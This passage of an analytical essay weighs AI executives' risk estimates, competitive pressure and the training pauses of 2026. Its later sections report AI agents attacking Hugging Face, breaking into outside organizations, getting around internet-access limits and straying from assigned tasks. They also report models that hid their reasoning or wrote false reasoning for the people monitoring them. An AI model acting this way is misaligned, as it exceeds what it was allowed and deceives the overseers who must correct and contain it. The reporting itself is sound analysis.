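None of the four reasons addresses the consent of the people in danger. Speaking in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reports. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death, which is lower than both Amodei's figure and the upper end of Musk's. Russell thinks the heads of the largest companies understand the danger and wants governments to stop the race, according to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With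 Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*.

Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions. This suggests he would accept some outside control, though it doesn't change who bears the risk.

Insurance normally makes a company pay for some of the danger it creates. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Lawsuits are limited too, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. So even if courts held AI companies fully liable, part of the risk they create would still fall on other people.

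Axios compares Hubinger's warning to a safety chief at Boeing telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. That risk is far higher than people accept from ordinary products. But unlike passengers, who can refuse to board, people who never use AI could still die in an AI catastrophe. Grounding an aircraft also removes the danger it poses, while closing one AI company would leave its competitors in business.

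### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics doubt that leaders believe their own figures. Warnings can work as marketing, because a product that sounds frightening also sounds powerful. Hubinger's warning came weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, which could value the company at $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people took the warning for either a terrible gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing". The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall also suggested that marketing before stock market debuts might explain some of the warnings.

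Some people also suspect that fear of AI helps established companies win rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that some in the field think Amodei wants to shut out the competition. LeCun considers centralised control of AI a bigger danger than an AI takeover, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction lets executives avoid discussing harms that already exist, such as those from data centres and military AI. This may be true even if the executives' fears are sincere, so it is weak evidence on whether the figures are too high.

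The marketing objection also weakens the charge of recklessness. If Amodei invented the 25% figure to impress investors and believes the risk is 1%, he is misleading the public but accepting far less risk than his critics say.

Amodei says his concerns are genuine, but this is weak evidence because he would say so either way. Statements that leaders made before they had anything to sell are better evidence. Legg gave his range in 2011, long before chatbots were a business. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By 2023, when he ran a valuable company, he said he didn't expect everyone to go extinct. If he had been using fear to sell a product, his warnings should have become stronger once he had one. The early warnings may still have helped him attract money and staff to a new organisation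 devoted to safe AI.

Anthropic's prospectus is another test of whether AI companies use fear to attract investors, because companies write prospectuses to sell shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus as warning that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that Anthropic's efforts to reduce them might fail. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that the founders believe it. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. If Anthropic thought fear would attract investors, it would probably have emphasized the risk more.

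Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reposted Axios article, says that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately planning for the public and political revolt that would follow a catastrophic AI event. This suggests they take some dangers seriously, but the event they expect is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water, which is far smaller than the catastrophes their p(doom) figures refer to. OpenAI says its exercises don't treat any scenario as inevitable.

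Researchers outside the companies have less to gain from a successful stock market listing. In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,489 AI researchers gave a median probability of 10% and an average of 18% for human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

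## Whether market competition feels existential to AI companies

AI company leaders who point to their competitors usually mean that one company's restraint would achieve little. Some also fear what would happen if a rival won, which could make them accept more risk. People in the industry often call this competition "existential", but they use the word for three different fears: that a company might go bankrupt, that it might survive but no longer matter, or that a rival might control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and through it everyone else.

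### Bankruptcy

Anthropic's prospectus covers the danger of bankruptcy in detail. Since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however its business does, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, so they can cut their spending at any time. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could leave it short of cash and at greater risk of default. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

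The $417 billion in commitments equals nearly 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. But *From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that revenue then rose 47% in a single quarter, to $16.96 billion, and at that pace the commitments equal about six years of revenue. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, reported that the company's cloud agreements run for seven to ten years, so the commitments would come to between $42 billion and $60 billion a year. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and raised another $107 billion in November, so it would probably take a long slump to bankrupt the company.

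Even if an AI company went bankrupt, its leaders would not lose everything. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares when the company went public, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, that brought them about $1.9 billion. In a bankruptcy they would lose their company and most of their remaining fortune, but unlike the leaders of a conquered country, they would keep their freedom.

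### Irrelevance

Companies with large businesses outside AI can survive bigger losses, and their leaders describe a fear of losing the AI race rather than of going bankrupt. For example, Larry Page, who co-founded Google and still controls its parent company with Sergey Brin, supposedly said that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. The remark is hearsay. Ground News' *Ultimately, the People Who Benefit Most From the Technological Revolution* repeats it from a single outlet, without a date, and the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in 2024 that Page had evidently said it many times inside Google.

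Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar comparison in a podcast interview on 18 September 2025 (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025). He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". If superintelligence arrived early, he said, a company that had built too slowly would be "out of position" for the most important technology in history (Briefly, *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*). Meta had recently committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and other infrastructure through 2028, according to Fortune (2025).

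Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. He gave a practical reason, which was that Google could put surplus data centres to other uses.

All three men were comparing defeat with wasted money. Someone may be willing to waste $200 billion and still refuse a 1% chance of human extinction. The men's remarks suggest they think losing would be very damaging, but don't show what chance of catastrophe they would accept to avoid it.

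Private messages are better evidence of fear than public statements, because people don't write them to impress the public. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in machine learning. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. Scott's message became public during the US government's antitrust case against Google.

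In December 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and had moved teams onto AI products. Three years later, after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025). OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse. Both accounts rely on leaked internal material. The paused projects were commercial, so the code red is evidence that OpenAI feared losing users, but not that it became less careful about safety.

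### A rival in control of superintelligence

Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders worried about who would control advanced AI before they had a product to sell. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk that he too feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever also worried that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let Musk become a dictator.

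The emails are strong evidence that this fear existed early, though Altman was seeking support from a man who already distrusted Google. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) calls the wish to finish ahead of less careful rivals "benevolent preemption", and thinks Amodei, Musk and Altman have all used it to justify their companies' speed.

Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, similarly writes in Mint that he suspects no leader of a top AI company trusts the others with so much power. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg called the concentration of AI its biggest risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

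The fear that a rival will rule the world comes closest to a government's fear of conquest. A founder whose company fails can take another job, but he couldn't escape that rival's rule. However, a founder with this fear should care a great deal about which rival wins. He would have little reason to dread losing to a company he trusted, whereas a founder who fears bankruptcy has reason to dread losing to anyone.

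### Why there might be only one winner

All three fears are stronger in people who expect a winner-take-all market, in which the first or best competitor captures nearly all the value. The main argument for expecting one is that AI can speed up AI research, so the company with the best model would improve it fastest and pull further ahead. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that stage "closing the loop". The blogger Thezvi reads the company's prospectus as making closing the loop the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails, though this is Thezvi's summary and not the company's wording.

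Fixed costs could also leave room for only a few companies. Training a model costs about the same whether it has a million customers or a billion. Suppose AI companies together earn $100 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each must spend $40 billion a year on training. The market can then support two companies. If competition cuts the $100 billion to $60 billion, the market can support only one.

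Lasn (2026) thinks in *Anthropic Has No Moat* that high costs keep out small companies but not Google, OpenAI, Meta or Musk's SpaceXAI. The cost of computing power therefore seems a better reason to expect a handful of winners than just one.

A leading company could also keep its position if its users' data improved its models or if users were reluctant to leave. Lasn, a software developer who uses Anthropic's Claude models every day, doubts that users are reluctant to leave. Customers keep their instructions and data on their own computers, and he thinks they could switch to another model in an afternoon. Having more users also doesn't make Claude work better for each customer, whereas a payment card becomes more useful as more shops accept it.

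### Leads, prices and revenue

So far none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, according to TechCentral.ie. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail these paid models by only about four months on average. Rajan expects followers to keep catching up, partly because companies can hire each other's staff. In November 2026, Amodei said the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

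A company might keep its customers after losing the technical lead. The table compares revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. The early figures come from Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025), and OpenAI's latest figure comes from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue around the start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | About $1 billion |
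| Monthly users in late 2025 | 800 million | 20 million |
| Annualized revenue in autumn 2026 | $50 billion | About $68 billion |

(The $68 billion is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The $50 billion is what OpenAI told investors, according to an unnamed source, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.)

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI even though OpenAI had forty times as many users, which is hard to explain if users' habits decide the market. OpenAI's revenue still grew about ninefold. But even if only one company will eventually survive, all of them can grow rapidly until the market stops growing.

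Prices have fallen even faster than revenue has grown. According to the investment research company Morningstar, the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to about 50 cents in late 2026. TechCentral reports that open-weight models handled more than half the text that passed through the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel. Customers seem willing to pay much more for a model only while it is the best available.

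More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that stopped releasing models for a year could therefore lose a large part of its sales, even if no rival had won permanently. The figure somewhat overstates this danger, because many customers move to the newest Claude model without considering a competitor. Still, a short-lived lead can make a pause expensive, so companies may feel considerable pressure even when the lead changes often.

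Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each fell behind for a few months without becoming irrelevant, which suggests that companies can recover. Google became a leader again after its code red, and OpenAI's sales kept growing after its own. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a rough patch for its models, and expects the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to restore the company's position.

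### What investors seem to expect

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They closed 17% above the offer price, which made the company worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it has yet to issue. OpenAI was reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

These valuations could reflect an expectation that several companies will win, or that only one will and investors don't know which. If three companies each had a one-in-three chance of becoming a monopoly worth $5 trillion, each would be worth about $1.7 trillion, even though two would end up with nothing. A better test would be whether one company's shares fall when another releases a better model. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks by the end of November, so they offer little evidence yet.

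Analysts also saw a winner-take-all contest for investors' money. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports their argument that listing first could be decisive, because investors might not want two enormous AI offerings at once. Yet SpaceX, which owns a rival AI business, had raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November, including private sales of shares. OpenAI decided to wait until 2027.

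On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the company's shares rose more than 10% that day. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. But the rise would be surprising if many investors believed that six weeks could decide which AI companies survive.

### Could self-improving AI make a lead permanent?

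People who expect a single winner can accept all these figures but argue that they describe the wrong period. The lead changed often while people still did most of the research, but on this view, once an AI system can improve itself, the company that owns it will move too fast for anyone to catch up. Tan builds this expectation into his model by assuming that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. He finds, however, that waiting can become worthwhile again if the loser keeps something, so much of his pessimism depends on that assumption.

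Faster research alone doesn't make a lead permanent. Suppose one company is two months ahead of another. If both double their systems' capability every four months, the leader's system is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If instead each doubling takes half as long as the one before (four months, then two, then one), the leader's system is twice as capable after its second doubling and nearly five times as capable after its fourth. In both cases the follower reaches each level of capability two months after the leader.

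The leader can make its advantage permanent only if it uses those two months to stop the follower. Rajan thinks permanent dominance is implausible unless the winner disables or destroys its competitors, which he hopes nobody intends. A leader might also persuade its government to do this, or use its superior AI to buy up the chips its rivals need. Two months is a short time to do any of these, but it might be enough for a system that is already five times as capable and improving every week.

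Past changes in which company leads are therefore weak evidence about a period of rapid self-improvement. If AI-driven research were starting to produce a permanent winner, the gap between the leader and its followers should be growing. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it saw early signs of AI speeding up its own development, but the leading companies were still only months apart in November. This counts slightly against the winner-take-all expectation, though AI had not yet fully automated its own development by then.

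### What losing costs different companies

Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI tools. Big Technology noted in 2025 that Anthropic earned most of its money by selling its models to other businesses, so its success would depend on the technology. Google and Meta have other revenue from advertising, Microsoft has software and cloud computing, and SpaceXAI belongs to a company that launches rockets. Google also owns shares in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, so Google would recover part of its loss if Anthropic won.

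The next table uses invented values to compare the two types of company. Winning is worth 100 and catastrophe −900, as in the starting example for critical risk. An ordinary defeat is worth −10 to a diversified company and −100 to a single-product company. If the winner takes permanent control of the world, defeat is worth −400 to the leader of either company, the value used earlier for a government facing severe defeat.

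| Leader's estimate of the chance that the winner takes permanent control | Critical risk, diversified company | Critical risk, single-product company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 20% |
| 20% | 19% | 26% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If a leader estimates a 20% chance that a rival would rule the world, losing is worth −88 on average to the leader of the diversified company, about a fifth as bad as a severe defeat is for a government, and −160 to the leader of the single-product company, two-fifths as bad. A leader would have to be certain that a rival would rule the world to fear losing as much as the government fears severe defeat. The market evidence gives little reason for such certainty, but leaders act on what they believe, and the founders' emails suggest that some took the possibility seriously.

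Having other businesses protects a company from bankruptcy and, to some extent, from irrelevance. It gives no protection from a rival's superintelligence, so the difference between companies with and without other businesses shrinks as fear of a rival's superintelligence grows. If Page or Zuckerberg were convinced that the winner would control everyone, Google's and Meta's advertising income would let them stay in the race longer but would not make them any more cautious than Amodei.

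The table assumes that leaders give full weight to the harm of a catastrophe. Someone who cared only about the company's survival would consider bankruptcy as bad as human extinction, since both would end the company. If the head of a single-product company thought this way and expected to go bankrupt after losing, the critical risk would be 100%, as it was for the politician who cared only about staying in office. Few founders can think this way, because they would personally survive a bankruptcy.

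## What AI companies have done when safety cost them time

Several AI companies have written down what they will do if a competitor is less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would make the adjustment public. It also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's and to make no change that meaningfully added to the overall risk of severe harm.

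In a looser clause, Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 states that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A footnote to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 states that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without proper ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

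This turns the argument that others would build it anyway into company policy. The argument works fairly well for misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so once a careless company has released such a model, stricter safeguards elsewhere achieve little. The argument works badly for misalignment, because each company's system could escape control whatever the others have released. Suppose two unsafe systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first creates a risk of 5%, and the second raises the total to 9.75%, adding almost as much risk as the first.

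### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Apart from that footnote, Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Its new policy of 24 February 2026 dropped the promise. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing. The policy also lists measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs, but does not commit the company to them if others refuse. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. According to Futurism, it also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate".

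Amodei describes a decision from 2022 that followed the same reasoning. Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Once ChatGPT had started one, Anthropic felt free to release its own model. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that "probably the world gained a few months", at a clear cost to the business. This is Amodei's own account, and Futurism calls it mythologizing.

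Fudenberg and Koh's model offers some support for making a pause conditional on having a significant lead. In the model, the danger grows as the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety research, so the leader most needs to slow down. But by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they don't regard a few months as a significant lead, no company has to pause under such a condition.

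### The halts of 2026

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, even though it had dropped the pledge. In October, Amodei wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer. In The Next Web's less favourable account, Anthropic weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown and then released the model, all within six months.

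Most of the later halts came after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) did things nobody had authorized. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations during security tests.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
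| 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Most training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date | An agent that got around limits on its internet access |
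| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date | The model did not reliably stay within its assigned tasks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident |

Both of OpenAI's August halts concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic was the second leading company to reveal that it had paused advanced training. One of the two incidents behind Anthropic's pause involved unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. The Associated Press gave a different reason for OpenAI's September pause, which was that agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

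OpenAI said in a statement on 18 November that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its developers needed more time to bring the model up to the company's safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the model. OpenAI had also introduced Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs its models run and can quickly stop them.

The companies gave up time on future models in these halts, but none of the halts took a product off the market. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, between two of its pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month and two more models on 9 November. Being able to keep releasing models matters a good deal to Anthropic, because most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old.

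The incidents also hit both companies within weeks of each other. A company that stops for two weeks falls less than two weeks behind its main rival if that rival is stopping too. The visible danger therefore had some of the same effect as an agreement to stop, although the two companies had not made one.

### Six weeks in the winter

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous collection of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required better alignment than it could yet achieve, and better protection for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). No incident had prompted the decision,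 so this delay is the hardest to explain as a reaction to trouble.

During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But it continued smaller research projects, which will make up for part of the lost time. Amodei says he will extend the delay if security is still unsatisfactory in January.

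Moving researchers to other teams could slow the company even after the delay ends, because they may not go back.

Six weeks is little time to lose given how much faster Anthropic has become. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that pace continues, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still progress about 1.8 times as fast over the year as it did before.

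Amodei instead measures the delay against Anthropic's competitors and calls it "very substantial". If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would erase nearly half its lead. The delay is a large commercial sacrifice, but it slows AI development only slightly.

### What the leaders say restraint costs

Amodei set out his case for slowing down in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

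He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments.
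3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which barely slows the company. The steps that would slow it down depended on other people. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". On this account, a company loses little by holding back if everyone joins, but a lot if it acts alone.

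In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former Treasury official Connor Martin describes the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He adds that the stock market pushes both companies to move fast, and AI shares fell in the days after the essay. Altman nevertheless said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing.

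*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) appeared on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

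He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' actions can change that chance. This is a reasonable objection to how people use his 25%. A leader who can lower the risk by waiting has to decide both whether to go ahead and how long to wait.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a lab loses by waiting. With his values, three labs that are level each have a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. If one falls six weeks behind, its chance drops to about 31%, and the average value of its business if no catastrophe happens drops by 3.4%. (This ignores the small loss from earning the money later.) If the lab thought the risk of catastrophe was 25%, it would break even if the delay cut that risk to 22.4%. The delay would be in the lab's own interest if it expected six weeks of safety work to reduce the risk by more than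 this, but if it expected a smaller reduction, it would be giving something up for other people.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what Amodei expects the six weeks to achieve. The delay is also weak evidence of how much total risk he would accept, because Anthropic plans to start the training run afterwards with whatever risk remains.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's second one. They proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. The limit would rise in stages, and a company would have to show it could handle the dangers of one stage before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can follow what the model is doing.

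OpenAI wants to track progress through these stages with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

Like Amodei, the two men say that without common rules, a cautious company would lose to competitors who ignored the risks. They say that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control over it. UA.News points out that they do not explain what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law that would bar companies from using a much more powerful new model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and would let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain.

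### The regulatory-capture objection

David Sacks, who advised President Donald Trump on AI, thinks Anthropic's warnings serve its business. In October 2025 he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to control it, often to keep out competitors. He repeated the charge after Amodei's September essay, telling people to "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic".

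Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) gives the longest version of this argument. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge stock market listing. In a short period, the company had also agreed to buy $35 billion of computing power from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon. One Chinese analyst called the proposal an attempt by the leading companies to turn a brief technical lead into a lasting barrier. Another suggested that audits and safety tests would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders.

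Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and Amodei had asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, so the newspaper has an interest of its own. It also cited a report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, although the company had disclosed its summer halt more than two weeks earlier. The argument about computing contracts is stronger. Anthropic has to pay for them whether or not it trains anything, which will make a long pause harder to afford. But the contracts don't prove that Amodei is insincere, since a careful company needs chips too.

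Whether the proposals would protect Anthropic depends on the rule. If tests and audits cost $100 million a year, they would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue but all the revenue of a startup that earned $100 million. A waiting period before a powerful new model can help build the next one, however, would probably burden the company with the best model most, while competitors caught up. Export controls on chips help every American developer against its Chinese rivals, and Amodei supports three bills that would tighten them.

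In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, giving the company's critics more grounds to criticize its lobbying. One of its leading lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should set a minimum standard that states should be free to exceed in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. These positions would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits and stricter state rules, which suggests it was not acting only to protect itself, though it stated them publicly after the leak.

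The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge for a different reason. He argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas the debate over AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience with corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that the employees are sincere but thinks this makes matters worse, because if the company most worried about AI is building it, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too.

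Tech Trenches raises a more practical doubt, that nobody outside Anthropic can check the November delay. No outsider saw the original start date, and none will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which told investors that the company had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" and listed the postponement among the risks to the business.

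The prospectus is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company decided on the delay before it had public shareholders to impress, and disclosed the delay in a document where false statements carry legal penalties. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something must have been delayed.

The rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November does not show what the delay cost either. An index provider was adding the company that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares, and this buying would have hidden any small fall caused by the delay.

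Embedded evaluators could make future delays easier to verify. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also wants Amodei to explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely and how he would notice if he were wrong.

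The capture objection is therefore strongest against audits and export controls, which would burden Anthropic less than its rivals. It does not explain the halts well. OpenAI gained no obvious protection from competitors when it stopped its own training in September or withheld a finished model weeks before it was due. A simpler explanation is that its agents had embarrassed the company and frightened its staff, and that another attack would have harmed it more than the delay. That motive is also self-interested, but it leads a company to accept less risk.

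### Models that employees would not release

Some employees think the halts fall well short of what the danger requires. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These sources say that the strongest internal models are far more powerful than the ones on sale, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. In tests the models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some have hidden their reasoning or written out a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

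The employees disagree about what to do. Some expect to find a technical solution, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with their help. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

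The sources are anonymous, and the companies keep the models' abilities secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the fears are justified. Worried employees are also more likely to speak to a reporter. But these employees have more information than almost anyone else, and many of them own shares that would lose value if the companies stopped.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company might hold back even when it was costly, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The summer's attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the models that carried it out had not been released.

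Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it, but costs the company sales. It protects much less against misalignment if the company's researchers keep using the model and give it access to the company's computers and code. A company afraid of falling behind has good reason to allow this, since a stronger model speeds up research on the next one. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for that research for 14 days after training it, with exceptions for safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may extend the period.

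## What governments have done with AI under perceived military threat

The US military wants the latest AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set this target on 9 January 2026 in a strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense. He also told senior staff in the memo to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

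### Orders to hurry

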